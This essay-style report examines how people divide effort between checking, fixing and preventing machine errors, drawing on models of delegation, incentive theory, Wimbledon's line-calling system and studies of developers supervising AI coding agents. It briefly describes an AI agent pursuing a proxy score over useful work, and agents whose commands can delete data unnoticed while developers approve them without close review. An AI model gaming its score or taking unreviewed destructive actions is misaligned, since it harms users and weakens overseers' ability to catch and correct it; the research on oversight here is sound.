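Researchers also disagree about whether the lumberjack effect, a trade-off between routine performance and performance when automation fails, occurs in real control rooms. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) had expert operators carry out realistic tasks in a full-scope simulator and did not find the trade-off. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* that the experiment used an unsuitable form of automation and did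 not measure routine performance, so it could not have shown the trade-off.

In a response to another critic, Jamieson and Skraaning reexamined the meta-analysis's experiments from complex workplaces and questioned how it had combined results. The meta-analysis ranked the levels of automation in each experiment and compared that ranking with the ranking of the outcomes. This method can show that more automation tends to go with worse performance after a failure, but not how much worse. The evidence for the lumberjack effect therefore comes mainly from simpler laboratory tasks, and the size of the effect among experts at work is still uncertain.

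### Three reasons to check less

People may check less because a check isn't worth the effort, because they can't stay attentive, or because they think the machine is more reliable than it is. An employer needs to know which, since a higher bonus may help with only some of these causes.

Suppose a machine is wrong 15% of the time, each missed error costs the worker £1, and a check always finds the error but takes effort the worker values at 30p. A check then saves only 15p on average, so a worker who knows the error rate doesn't check. If a missed error costs £3 instead, a check saves 45p on average and the worker starts checking. A worker who believes the machine is wrong only 5% of the time expects a check to save 15p even when a missed error costs £3, so won't check until somebody corrects that belief. A worker who can no longer concentrate may open the right file, read it and still miss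 the error.

| | Saving effort | Limited attention | Misplaced trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed errors become more costly | Checks more | Little change | Little change if the person thinks errors are very rare |
| The person learns how often the machine is wrong | No change | No change | Checks more |
| Before missing an error, the person | did not look at the evidence | looked but did not notice | did not look, or explained the evidence away |

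Changing the workload is a weaker way to tell these explanations apart. A second task uses up attention, but it also makes time more valuable, so someone sensibly saving effort would check less too. The finding that people become complacent when they have several tasks therefore fits both explanations. A better test would keep the workload the same and change only how serious a missed error is.

Dell'Acqua's recruiters knew how accurate their AI system was and had practised with it, so misplaced trust is unlikely to explain the difference in time, unless the warmer description misled them. The fact-checkers' behaviour looks more like saving effort, because they cut back most where the machine's confidence was highest and a check was least likely to change the answer. But they often overrode the machine in those cases, which people who were only saving effort would not have done. Neither experiment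 varied the consequences of a mistake, so limited attention could also have contributed to both results.

A person can also make worse decisions with a machine's help without working any less. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) models people who forget that the machine has seen some of the same evidence they have. Suppose a doctor thinks a patient has a 50% chance of having a disease, and a test result raises this to 80%, or odds of 4 to 1. An AI system that has read the same test also reports 80%. A doctor who reads everything carefully but treats the AI's report as independent evidence multiplies the odds and gets 16 to 1, or 94%. If treatment is worthwhile only above 90%, the doctor will treat a patient who should not be treated.

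Amin and colleagues show that the harm depends on how much of the machine's information the person already has. With little overlap, even a weak machine helps. With moderate overlap, a weak machine makes decisions worse and a stronger one makes them better. With a lot of overlap, the person should decide without the machine until it is good enough to decide alone. In every case, as the machine improves, it eventually does best alone, unless people get better at using its advice. Double-counting was probably a minor problem for the fact-checkers, because their assessments were weakly correlated with the machine's.

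### Measuring effort as well as agreement

Because of such errors, accuracy alone cannot show whether people have stopped trying. The share of recommendations they follow is not a much better measure. A recruiter who never saw the worse AI's recommendations, and who was right 72.3% of the time independently of it, would still agree with it 61% of the time. The published, adjusted figure for recruiters who did see them was 53%. Either these recruiters deliberately disagreed with the AI, or the adjusted figure is not a simple share of decisions. In both cases, it clearly does not measure how carefully they read.

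*Show me the evidence* (2026), an experiment on fact-checking with AI, reports that people who trusted the AI system more were more likely to follow its advice. Trust accounted for about 18% of the variation in how often they followed the advice, but it was only weakly related to whether they used the evidence behind it. Counting how often people agree with the machine therefore doesn't show whether they read the evidence first.

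Time, clicks and gaze come closer to measuring effort, but each can mislead. Extra time may mean careful thought, confusion or a break. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, people had to stay on each listing for at least 20 seconds, so we can't tell from the recorded time who would have left after five seconds and who needed all 20. Dell'Acqua's unaided recruiters took 20 seconds on average, so a 20-second minimum would have hidden much of the variation in his experiment.

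Clicks record what people opened, but not whether they took it in. Eye tracking can show whether someone looked at the part of the screen that would have revealed the error, which would help separate people who didn't look from people who looked and missed it. But people can look at a number without taking it in, just as Bainbridge's operators could write one down without noticing what it was. The most convincing evidence of checking would combine clicks and eye tracking with errors planted in the machine's output, so that a researcher could see both where people looked and what they caught.

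What a machine shows people also affects how well they check. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) compared several kinds of AI help for people rating whether statements were factual, using cases where the AI system had fairly low confidence. Most kinds made people more accurate when the system's judgement was right and less accurate when it was wrong. The exception was showing only the search results and the evidence the system had found, without its judgement, which made people more accurate when the judgement was right and no less accurate when it was wrong. This may be partly because the evidence was often sound even when the judgement was wrong, so the result doesn't prove that people checked harder. But it suggests that a machine can save people the work of searching without giving them an answer to copy.

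## How should effort be divided between catching errors, fixing them and preventing them?

The recruiters and fact-checkers could improve a decision only by looking harder at the case in front of them. At work, people can also refuse to use the machine, redo what it got wrong, find out why it went wrong, or change the machine. They have to divide their time among these activities, and a more reliable machine reduces the need for some more than others.

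### Delegating, checking and redoing

*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who decides whether to hand a task to an AI system and how hard to check the result. A worker who finds an error redoes the task by hand, so the worker makes the final decision.

Let p_w be the chance that the worker gets the task right by hand, and p_a the machine's reliability. The worker hands the task over with probability d and then checks with effort s, which reveals an error with probability φ(s) if there is one. The task succeeds with probability

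(1 − d)p_w + d[p_a + (1 − p_a)φ(s)p_w].

The last term covers cases where the machine errs, the worker notices, and the worker's own attempt succeeds. The expected cost is

(1 − d)C_w + d[C_a + C_v(s) + (1 − p_a)φ(s)C_w],

where C_w is the cost of doing the task by hand, C_a the cost of running the machine and C_v(s) the cost of checking. As in line calling, checking costs something on every task the machine does, and redoing only after someone notices an error.

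In Huang and colleagues' main example, a success adds 8 to the worker's payoff and a failure subtracts 6. The worker is right 75% of the time and the machine 65%. Using the machine subtracts nothing, and checking its work with effort s subtracts s. The chance of noticing an error is 1 − 1/(1 + 2αs), where α is the worker's ability to verify. If a worker has α = 1, the highest value in the example, and doing the task by hand reduces their payoff by 2.5, they get 2.0 from working by hand, 3.1 from handing the task over unchecked, and 4.0 from handing it over with the amount of checking that maximizes the payoff.

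Noticing an error is worth 8 to this worker, because the second attempt succeeds three quarters of the time (14 × 0.75 = 10.5) and costs 2.5. The worker adds checking effort until a little more would cost as much as it brings in, which happens when

s = 2√(1 − p_a) − ½,

or at zero if this is negative.

| | Machine right 65% of the time | 85% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking effort per task | 0.68 | 0.27 | 0 |
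| Share of errors noticed | 58% | 35% | 0% |
| Tasks redone per 100 | 20.2 | 5.3 | 0 |
| Errors nobody notices per 100 | 14.8 | 9.7 | 5.0 |
| Checking cost per error noticed | 3.4 | 5.2 | – |

If the worker had kept checking with effort 0.68, the 85% reliable machine would have led to 8.7 redone tasks per hundred. The actual figure is 5.3 because the worker also checks less carefully. Each catch takes more effort as errors become rarer, and the worker stops checking when the machine's reliability reaches 93.75%. At that point, even the easiest catch would take effort worth 8, the full value of a catch.

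At 95% accuracy, the machine still makes five errors per hundred tasks, but the worker catches none of them and so can't fix them. An employer who sees repairs fall to zero can't tell from that figure whether the machine has stopped making errors or people have stopped looking for them.

Huang and colleagues also show how to fit the model to real data, using one clinician's readings of 38 cases from a chest X-ray dataset. The clinician got every finding right in 44.7% of cases when working alone and 39.5% when using the AI system, which got 36.8% by itself. Average time per case fell from 173 seconds to 117 with the AI. In the fitted model, the clinician caught only about 9% of the AI's errors and spent about 107 of the 117 seconds checking and about 10 redoing work. This division of time was inferred from the model's assumptions rather than observed, and one person's 38 cases can only illustrate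 the method. But the example shows how checking can take most of the time even when it leads to few repairs.

### Where behaviour jumps

In the table, checking fades out gradually as the machine improves. The sudden changes in this model come mostly from the decision whether to use the machine at all. The worker's payoff changes linearly with the share of tasks given to the machine, so the best share is either none or all, and a tiny change in the worker's or the machine's ability can switch it from one to the other.

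Suppose a faster worker can do the task by hand at a cost of 0.5. This worker does everything by hand when α is just below 0.59, but hands everything over and checks it with effort 0.87 when α is just above 0.59. The switch raises the success rate from 75% to 78%, so the employer gains.

Other jumps do harm. Suppose a worker can't recognise the machine's errors at all (α = 0), succeeds 75% of the time by hand, and bears a cost of 1 for working that way. When the machine is right 65% of the time, handing a task over lowers the chance of success by ten percentage points. That loss is worth 1.4 to the worker, who therefore keeps working by hand. When the machine is right 70% of the time, the loss is only 0.7, so the worker hands over everything unchecked. The machine's improvement thus lowers the success rate from 75% to 70%. In Huang and colleagues' example, a success is worth 26 more to the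 employer than a failure, and the employer bears 30% of the worker's costs. The employer therefore loses 1.3 from the drop in successes and saves only 0.3 in costs.

Checking can also stop abruptly if it is hard to get started. Suppose the first worker has to spend 0.1 opening files and getting oriented before checking anything. When the machine's reliability reaches about 87%, checking effort then drops from 0.22 to zero, and unnoticed errors jump from 9.0 to 13.1 per hundred tasks. Huang and colleagues find similar jumps when the first bit of checking is especially hard or reveals very little.

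The worker could spend the saved effort on other cases. *The Algorithmic Automation Problem* (2019) considers an organisation that has a fixed budget of human effort, leaves some cases entirely to an algorithm and divides the effort among the rest. Suppose a person has 100 minutes for 100 cases, 20 of them hard, and each minute spent on a case halves the chance of an error. That chance starts at 40% for a hard case and 4% for an easy one. Spending one minute on every case leaves an average of 5.6 errors. If a machine with a 2% error rate decides the easy cases, the person can spend five minutes on each hard one, and the average falls to about 1.9. The next 100 cases would still take another 100 minutes of the person's time.

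### Prevention and the number of cases

Design effort changes the machine, so it benefits all later cases. No published model appears to solve for the best division of effort among catching, troubleshooting and design when a machine has the final say, but a simple calculation shows which factors should matter.

Suppose a machine handles N cases with an error rate of p, and each error costs L. Design effort x costs x and cuts the error rate to p·exp(−x), so each unit removes about 63% of the remaining errors. The total cost is

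x + NLp·exp(−x),

which is lowest at x = ln(NLp), provided that NLp is more than 1. With L = 1 and p = 0.1, the best design effort is 2.3 for 100 cases and 6.9 for 10,000. It reduces the expected number of errors to one in both cases, from 10 and from 1,000. A hundred times as many cases would need a hundred times as much checking at the same effort per case, but only three times as much design.

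*AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026) uses the same exponential form for a related kind of work, verification. In its model, firms pay for checks, such as hidden tests for AI-written code, that reduce an AI agent's incentive to pursue a proxy score at the expense of useful work. Moving a little spending from AI capacity to verification would raise welfare in the model, although firms do not necessarily buy too little verification. Both models assume the exponential form for convenience. In practice, the last few errors may be much harder to remove than the first. Changing the machine may also introduce new errors because, as Bainbridge noted, designers make errors too.

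Halving a machine's error rate by itself lowers the best design effort by 0.7, just as it lowers the best checking effort. The best design effort rises only if the more reliable machine is also used for enough extra cases, or for cases where errors do more harm. If the error rate halves and the number of cases grows tenfold, the best design effort rises by 1.6.

Adding design to Huang and colleagues' example shows how kinds of effort replace one another. Suppose the machine starts at 65% reliability, each unit of design effort costs 100, and whoever decides bears all the costs and losses. If the error rate after design is e, errors and the work of dealing with them cost 6e + 4√e − 0.5 per case while checking is worthwhile, and 14e once it isn't. Design should continue until the next bit costs as much as it saves over all N cases.

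| Number of cases | Errors per 100 cases after design | Spent on checking | Spent on redoing | Spent on design | Spent on design if the machine has the final say |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 35 | 13.7 | 10.1 | 0 | 0 |
| 50 | 19 | 18.4 | 10.0 | 62 | 90 |
| 100 | 7.5 | 4.9 | 1.7 | 154 | 159 |
| 1,000 | 0.7 | 0 | 0 | 389 | 389 |
| 10,000 | 0.07 | 0 | 0 | 619 | 619 |

All the columns except the last assume that the person has the final say. With 20 cases, it is best to catch and redo errors and leave the machine as it is. With 50 or 100, it is best to divide effort between catching errors, redoing them and improving the machine's design. Above about 114 cases, design work makes the machine so reliable that checking individual cases is no longer worthwhile.

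The last column assumes that people can't change the machine's decision even when they catch an error, so nobody checks. With 50 cases, this raises design spending from 62 to 90, because no one can repair the errors that remain. With 1,000 cases, spending stays the same because nobody would be checking anyway. In this example, the shift from catching errors to design is due to the number of cases, and giving the machine the final say affects spending only when there are few cases.

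### Checking some cases to protect the rest

Designers need to know what goes wrong before they can prevent it. Catching an error can allow someone to correct that case, and it can also give designers an example to use in troubleshooting. The second benefit remains even when nobody can override the machine. The calculation above leaves it out, and so understates the value of checking.

Suppose one fault causes an error in one case per thousand. Each error costs £10, a check costs 10p and always finds the error, and an engineer with five examples can trace and remove the fault for £500. Checking a case only to correct that case is not worthwhile, because it costs 10p and saves 1p on average. But checking about 5,000 cases costs £500 and should turn up the five examples. Checking and repair together therefore cost £1,000 and save 1p on every later case, which is worthwhile if more than 100,000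 cases are still to come.

For a machine like this one, people should check a sample and stop once they have enough examples. The sample has to grow as the machine improves. If the fault spoiled one case in 10,000, finding five examples would take about 50,000 checks. Even if an operator is right that no single check is worthwhile, stopping may deprive the engineer of information worth having.

People can also save effort by checking only the end of a longer process. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026) models a job with several steps, in which a worker can let AI do a chain of steps and verify only the last result. That verification takes more effort if the earlier steps are likely to fail. Suppose a job has three steps, each check takes one unit of effort whether it covers one step or all three, and a failed check means repeating the work it covered and checking again. If each step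 works 90% of the time, verifying them separately takes 3.3 units on average, and verifying only the end takes 1.4. If each step works half the time, the figures are 6 and 8. Better machines can therefore let people check only the final step instead of every step, although a single check at the end may make it harder to tell which step failed.

### Making errors easier to fix

Design can also make errors easier to fix, which makes them more worth catching. In Huang and colleagues' example, if redoing a task took no effort, checking would be worthwhile until the machine was 95.2% reliable, instead of 93.75%. At 85% reliability, the worker would catch 6.5 errors per hundred tasks instead of 5.3. Catching an error that nobody could undo would not help in that case, however often the machine failed.

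This matters most when a machine acts without waiting for approval. In *When Agents Act Unwatched*, Shi and DiFranzo (2026) argue that when AI agents edit code, submit forms or change bookings while nobody watches each step, the work of verification shifts to setting permissions, keeping records, deciding where the agent must stop for approval, and arranging ways to repair damage. An approval step can prevent a wrong payment or message only if it comes before the agent sends it.

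Shi and DiFranzo reviewed 63 public documents about such systems, mostly research papers. Of these, 37 clearly described monitoring records, 6 clearly described where checkpoints were placed, and 2 clearly described how to recover from a wrong action. The counts don't show how often real systems lack recovery procedures, because the reviewers chose documents rich in technical detail and companies may have unpublished procedures. If the counts do reflect where the design effort went, developers have made errors easier to see but not much easier to undo.

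### Rewarding the work that shows

An operator can point to an error they caught but usually has nothing to show for one they prevented. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) explains why this difference matters when an employer pays for results. Its examples include factory workers who have to produce output and also look after their machines. If the employer pays for each unit of output and can't measure how well the workers treat the machines, the workers may neglect or abuse the machines.

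Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people will do a certain amount of work for a fixed wage and don't mind how they divide it. A bonus for one task then draws effort away from the others. If some essential task is impossible to measure, the best contract pays a fixed wage with no bonus, even when the other tasks are easy to measure and the worker doesn't mind financial risk.

Suppose an operator will work eight hours a day for a fixed wage. An hour of checking saves the employer £50. Each of the first three hours of troubleshooting saves £100, and further hours save nothing. If the employer asks for five hours of checking and three of troubleshooting, the operator's work saves £550. Now suppose the employer adds a bonus of £2 for every error caught, and the operator catches five an hour. The operator now spends ten hours a day checking and none troubleshooting. This saves £500, but the bonus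 costs £100, so the employer is £150 worse off even though the operator works two hours longer.

The problem is worse when prevention also removes the errors that earn the bonus. If one fault produces 20 errors a week and the operator catches them all, removing the fault would cost the operator £40 a week in bonuses. The operator would then have a reason to leave it alone even if removing it took no time, whereas Holmstrom and Milgrom's workers neglect the unrewarded task only because it takes time.

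A bonus for catching doesn't always harm troubleshooting. When the employer can measure catching but not prevention, and the worker does some of both, Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula for the best bonus rate is

(B₁ − B₂C₁₂/C₂₂) / [1 + rσ²(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂)].

B₁ is the value of a little more catching, and B₂ is the value of a little more prevention. C₁₁ and C₂₂ measure how quickly each task becomes more burdensome as the worker does more of it, and C₁₂ measures how much doing one adds to the burden of the other. The worker's dislike of risk is r, and σ² measures the noise in the record of catches.

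For example, let B₁, B₂, C₁₁, C₂₂ and rσ² all be 1. If the two tasks don't affect each other (C₁₂ = 0), the best bonus rate is 0.5. If they compete for the worker's energy (C₁₂ = 0.5), it falls to 0.29, or to zero if prevention is also worth twice as much as catching. But if catching an error makes it easier to trace (C₁₂ = −0.5) and the two tasks are equally valuable, the best rate rises to 0.86. An operator who has just seen a fault may understand it better than anyone who reads about it later, so rewarding catches could encourage troubleshooting too.

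The employer could instead split the job. Holmstrom and Milgrom find that when two workers put in different amounts of effort, one should do all the tasks that are easiest to measure and the other those that are hardest. The employer can then offer strong bonuses for catching errors without drawing anyone away from design. But their model leaves out any benefit from having the same person do related tasks. If the person who catches an error is best placed to trace it, splitting the job loses that advantage.

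### Why firms keep repairing the same faults

Firms can neglect prevention even when they don't pay bonuses for catching errors. Repenning and Sterman (2001), in *Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened*, draw on more than a dozen case studies of firms that tried to improve how they worked. Overtime spent reworking defective products raises usable output only while the overtime lasts. Removing the cause of the defects permanently reduces the need for rework, but the results take time, and output falls in the meantime.

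A made-up example shows how this delay can mislead a manager. A team spends 20 hours a week fixing 20 errors and four hours on troubleshooting, which removes old faults as fast as new ones appear. Under pressure to produce more, the team stops troubleshooting, and the number of errors then grows by one a week. The team gains four hours in the first week and three in the second. In the fifth week it gains nothing, and by the end of the ninth it has lost all the time it had saved. It now has 28 errors a week to fix, which leaves less time for troubleshooting than it had at the start.

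Repenning and Sterman call this the "capability trap". Managers may not notice the trap because output rises soon after they apply pressure. In one of Repenning and Sterman's examples, pressure adds six hours of productive work per person per week, two from people wasting less time and four from cutting improvement work. A manager who can't see where the extra hours came from concludes that people had been slacking and applies more pressure. Firms then promote the people who rescue failing projects, and those people tend to favour others like themselves.

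Repenning and Sterman's other study, *Capability Traps and Self-Confirming Attribution Errors in the Dynamics of Process Improvement* (2002), shows that a firm can escape the trap. They interviewed 56 people in a division of an American carmaker. One programme there cut the average time to make a product from about 15 days to less than one, partly by asking which steps added value, and freed enough floor space to make two planned factories unnecessary. But when the manager behind that programme tried to reform product development, the effort missed most of its goals. Engineers said they had no time to learn the new tools while meeting their deadlines. Neither study concerns machines that make the final decision, but a machine that keeps producing while its faults accumulate could put an organisation in the same trap.

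### When the operator cannot change the machine

The operator who sees a machine's errors often has no power to redesign it. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, describes work spread across several roles. An operator may monitor individual outputs, a specialist may review borderline cases, and developers may study how the system behaves over time. A compliance officer may check that operators and developers are talking to each other. Responses range from correcting one output to redesigning the system, but not everyone who notices a problem can use all of them.

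A vendor that supplies many customers is often best placed to do the design work, because one improvement helps all of them. Suppose 100 customers each have 100 cases, with L = 1 and p = 0.1 as before. If each customer improved its own copy of the machine, the best total effort would be 230, leaving 100 expected errors. If the vendor improved the machine once for everyone, the best effort would be 6.9, leaving one expected error across all customers.

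The vendor will do this only if it bears the cost of errors, for instance by losing customers or paying compensation. If it bears a share v of the cost, its best design effort is ln(vNLp). A vendor that bears 10% of the cost puts in 4.6 units of effort and leaves ten errors, and one that bears 1% puts in 2.3 and leaves a hundred. If it bears 0.1% or less, it does no design work.

Ownership can change who has a reason to look after the machine. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, an employee uses equipment that belongs to the firm and so gains nothing from improving it, while a contractor owns the equipment and benefits if it becomes more valuable. The contractor also needs strong rewards for output, or may spend too much time on the equipment. In their example of fast-food chains, franchisees kept at least 90% of sales, while managers of company-owned restaurants usually received no bonus for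 sales or profit. Similarly, a contractor who owns a machine and is paid only for correct decisions has a reason to prevent errors that an operator on a fixed wage lacks.

Even a vendor with good reasons to improve its machine depends on customers to report what went wrong. Suppose a useful report takes £30 worth of an operator's time to write and would lead to an improvement worth £5 to each of 100 customers. The report is worth £500 in total, but the customer whose operator writes it gets back only £5, so nobody writes it unless the vendor pays for reports or a contract requires them. The approval standard for electronic line calling requires such reports, but only for faults that appear during evaluation.

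## Has human work moved to troubleshooting and design?

When a machine handles many cases, moving effort from catching errors to preventing them can be worthwhile, but it is harder to find out whether people have done so. The best evidence would be measured hours showing how the same people divided their time before and after a machine took over. The next best evidence is records of what people did, such as the code they changed. Surveys rely on people's memory of how they spent their time. Interviews with a few people can explain a change but can't show how common it is, and a single case shows only that the change can happen.

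Even good figures can mislead if they show only how people divide their time. Suppose a developer spends 20 hours a week writing code and 10 hours checking and troubleshooting it. If a machine cuts the writing to 5 hours, checking and troubleshooting rise from a third of the work to two thirds, although the developer does no more of either. Checking and troubleshooting are leftover work, which people still do because the machine can't. Anything the developer does with the 15 hours saved is chosen effort. Some of those hours might go into removing old faults that nobody had time to fix, and some into breaks. Leftover work tends to get done because the job can't be finished without it, but people do extra prevention only if they have the time, the skill and a reason.

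### Wimbledon without line judges

At Wimbledon in 2025, a machine had full authority over line calls. Armstrong (2025) reports that the tournament replaced all 300 of its line judges and kept about 80 of them as on-court assistants, who did no judging. Most of the new work went to other people, the operators and officials who ran and watched the system. The published figures give the number of people, not the hours they worked.

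Part of that work is switching the system off between matches and on again, and in the shutdown described earlier, someone switched it off during a match by mistake. Fendrich reported that the chair umpire had called the first two of the three affected points himself. Sally Bolton, the club's chief executive, said that the umpire was also at fault, along with the review official and the Hawk-Eye official who should have told him that the system was down. One person had made an error in running the machine and three others had failed to catch it in time, but nobody had misjudged a ball.

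Within hours of Bolton's remarks, the club announced that it had changed the system's design so that operators could no longer switch off the ball tracking by hand. Preventing that error no longer depended on four people staying careful in every match. But the change prevented only one kind of error, and the system made a mistake over Taylor Fritz's shot later in the same tournament.

Running the system was left to people because the cameras couldn't start themselves. The club chose to remove the switch after learning from a very public failure what to change. Neither the umpire nor the former line judges could have made that decision.

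### What developers say about their time

Software offers much more evidence, because machines now write a large share of the code. For *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering*, Vella and Blincoe (2026) asked professional engineers in October 2024 and again in April 2025 whether using an AI assistant meant they spent more or less time on each of six tasks. The table shows the average answers of the 88 engineers who rated the tasks both times. A score of 1 means much less time, 3 means about the same and 5 means much more.

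| Task | October 2024 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Writing code | 2.10 | 1.92 |
| Refactoring (tidying code without changing what it does) | 2.48 | 2.39 |
| Designing | 2.94 | 2.89 |
| Testing | 2.52 | 2.77 |
| Debugging | 2.84 | 2.84 |
| Reviewing code | 2.93 | 3.16 |

In April 2025, 82% of all respondents said they spent less time writing. Debugging and designing, the tasks closest to troubleshooting and design, hardly changed. Each change in the table could be due to chance, but reviewing, testing and debugging together gained on the other three tasks by more than chance would explain. Their average score in April 2025 was only 2.92, so engineers thought checking took a larger share of their time but no more hours than it would have without AI.

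These categories may leave out some of the new work. Engineers described telling the assistant what to do, judging its suggestions and deciding what to keep, which Vella and Blincoe call "supervisory engineering work". Someone who reads a suggestion before accepting it may not think of that as reviewing code.

### What the records show

*Evolving with AI* (Sergeyuk, Huang and colleagues, 2026) examined two years of logs from 800 developers who used programming tools made by JetBrains. The half who used AI produced and deleted much more code than the others, and switched more often between activities. In a separate survey, 62 professionals who used AI mostly noticed a change in their productivity, and thought that little else about how they worked had changed.

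The logs are evidence against the idea that people stop producing code once a machine can do it, but they don't show why people deleted so much. A developer may delete code to fix the machine's mistakes, or because a draft that took seconds to produce is easy to discard. The developers also chose whether to use AI, so those who used it may have differed in other ways from those who didn't.

Vella and Blincoe summarise two other studies of work records whose results seem to conflict. Xu and colleagues studied open-source projects, which outside volunteers can contribute to, before and after the introduction of GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant. After its introduction, the projects' core developers reviewed 6.5% more code and wrote 19% less. The other study found that access to Copilot moved developers, especially less experienced ones, towards coding and away from project management.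 Both results could be true. If AI helps less experienced people write more code, core developers have more to review, and their extra reviewing is work left over from other people's use of AI.

Writing code was also the smaller part of the job before AI assistants. Sergeyuk and colleagues cite a study from that period in which developers spent about 70% of their time reading, navigating and reviewing code. A machine that wrote every line would have left most of that work in place.

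### Why measured hours are hard to get

In METR's early 2025 trial, which measured time directly, AI tools made experienced developers 19% slower. According to *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026), those developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions and spent 9% of their time cleaning up its code. The trial is now mostly of historical interest.

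METR (2026) began a follow-up in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks, again deciding at random whether a developer could use AI on each task. Ten developers from the first trial now took an estimated 18% less time with AI, with a margin of error from 38% less to 9% more. New recruits took an estimated 4% less, with a margin from 15% less to 9% more. METR thinks the true gains were probably larger, because the people and tasks that stood to gain most were missing. Some developers refused to take part because they would have had to do half their work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had left out tasks they didn't want to do without it. METR had also cut pay from $150 an hour to $50.

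METR's participants often did unrelated work while waiting for the AI, and found it hard to say how long each task had taken. Suppose a developer spends 10 minutes instructing an AI system, waits 40 minutes, then spends 15 minutes reviewing its work. The task takes 25 minutes if the developer does something else during the wait, and 65 if they just watch. If the same task takes 50 minutes by hand, AI either halves the time or adds 30%. Even a perfect record of total time would not show how much of it the developer spent on checking or design.

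### Effort before the machine starts

More developers now use AI agents, which can plan a programming task, edit files and run commands. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 survey in which 31% of developers used agents and a smaller follow-up in April 2026 in which 59% did.

For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025 about how they supervise these agents. The developers set limits before giving an agent any task, planned the task with it and reviewed the result, but they rarely watched it work.

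Participants therefore put much of their effort in before there was any output to check. One kept and constantly improved a file of basic instructions that helped the agent understand the project. Another listed things the agent must never delete. This is design effort, because it benefits every later task. Participants also split large tasks into small ones, or wrote the crucial piece of code themselves and let the agent build on it. This counts as care, because it helps one particular task start well.

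Some of them chose to do this to prevent errors, so that they would have less to review and repair afterwards. But some of the work was left to them because the agent needed someone to spell out details that a colleague could guess, down to which programming language to use. The amount of work also varied. One participant used the default settings and had never explored the others.

Troubleshooting had become harder. A participant who wanted to make a very small change, such as to a font size, spent quite a while working out how the code worked because the agent had written it. Asking the agent for a correction also led to more checking, because the agent might change other parts of the code at the same time. If each full review takes 20 minutes, two rounds of corrections bring the total review time to an hour.

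Participants coped by taking shortcuts, such as reading the agent's plan and assuming the agent had followed it, skimming the code, or trusting the agent when they didn't know the subject. They also relied heavily on tests, small programs that check whether the code does what it should. One participant argued that if people took full responsibility for the tests, nobody would need to look at the code. This shift resembles design work because a good test takes effort once and can catch the same error in every later version, though a badly written one can give false reassurance each time it runs.

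Twelve of the 17 participants worked for Microsoft, as the researchers did, and they were heavy users who seldom had to worry about the cost of running the agent. They also gave their agents fairly small tasks, which may be why they saw little need to watch them. Agents that work for hours on something important may need more attention.

### What developers check, and what they let through

Wu and colleagues surveyed 203 developers in August and September 2026. Most said that agents reduced their workload, but many found supervising the agents mentally demanding. Even among those who carefully reviewed most or all of an agent's code, 61% often approved at least one kind of action, such as running a command or reading a file, without looking closely. A command can delete data without leaving a trace in the finished code, so careful code review won't reveal the deletion.

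Developers who knew of security or privacy problems with agents were more likely to approve actions this way. Knowing about the risk evidently wasn't enough to make people check, although those who use agents most may hear about more problems. Wu and colleagues also cite records from millions of sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Experienced users let it act without asking more often, but also interrupted it more often. They seem to have replaced routine approval with stepping in when something looked wrong.

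When Wu and colleagues asked what would persuade developers to give agents more freedom, more than half the answers included limits on what the agent could do, a clearer view of what it was doing, or a way to undo its actions. Developers can set some limits themselves, but much of this design work falls to the companies that make the agents.

People also review a machine's code differently from a colleague's. In *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026), 239 reviewers ranked eight activities by how much time each took. Running the code rose from an average rank of 6.0 for human-written changes to 4.9 for AI-written ones. Writing feedback fell from about 5.3 to 6.1, and understanding the author's intent also fell. These ranks don't measure hours, so an activity can fall in rank while taking just as long. If reviewers do write less feedback, they could prevent fewer errors, because a colleague who reads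 a comment may avoid the same mistake next time, while an agent may repeat it unless somebody changes its instructions.

Even reviewing may shift from people to machines. *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (2026) reports that code review takes 10–15% of developers' time and describes organisations that now use AI agents for some of this reviewing. Developers still have to check and deal with many of the agents' comments.

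### Work that would not have happened otherwise

The best sign that people are choosing to take on extra work is that they use AI for tasks they would otherwise have left undone. *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026), a case study of coding agents, found that engineers used them to work on unfamiliar code, do jobs they had been putting off, and explore ideas. Only one of 44 said the work would have happened anyway, but more slowly. Some of the postponed jobs may have been repairs, but much of the effort went into learning and new projects, and it often produced no finished code, so it shouldn't all be counted as prevention.

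The engineers also described work that was left for them to do. About one in five mentioned the effort of prompting and steering the agent, and 18% mentioned verifying its output, which sometimes took more time than the agent had saved. Among technical staff who used agents, 31% said the agents had increased their mental load and 51% said the agents had reduced it.

Engineers reported only the hours that their own tool saved them or added to their work, which leaves out time spent on colleagues' AI-generated material. An engineer who saves three hours by passing on unread code would report that saving even if a colleague then spends four hours checking the code, a net loss of one hour for the team.

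### Scientists with more ideas than they can test

Scientists also do a mixture of work they choose and work that machines leave to them. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) reports on a survey in which scientists in the United States and Britain said that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. They chose to put most of that time back into research.

Testing and checking took up some of the time scientists saved with AI. Hall, in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, reports that 44% of 637 scientists said their main bottleneck had moved to later stages, such as experiments and data collection, and 41% had a growing backlog of untested hypotheses. Of those who saved time, 46% spent more than a quarter of that time checking AI output.

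A bottleneck can move without anyone changing how they work. Suppose a laboratory can test five hypotheses a month, and AI raises the number its scientists think of from five to ten. The backlog then grows by five a month, even if nobody spends more time on experiments. The survey is good evidence that testing now holds research back, but weaker evidence that scientists have moved their effort into it. The researchers recruited the scientists through online panels, which may have attracted frequent users of AI.

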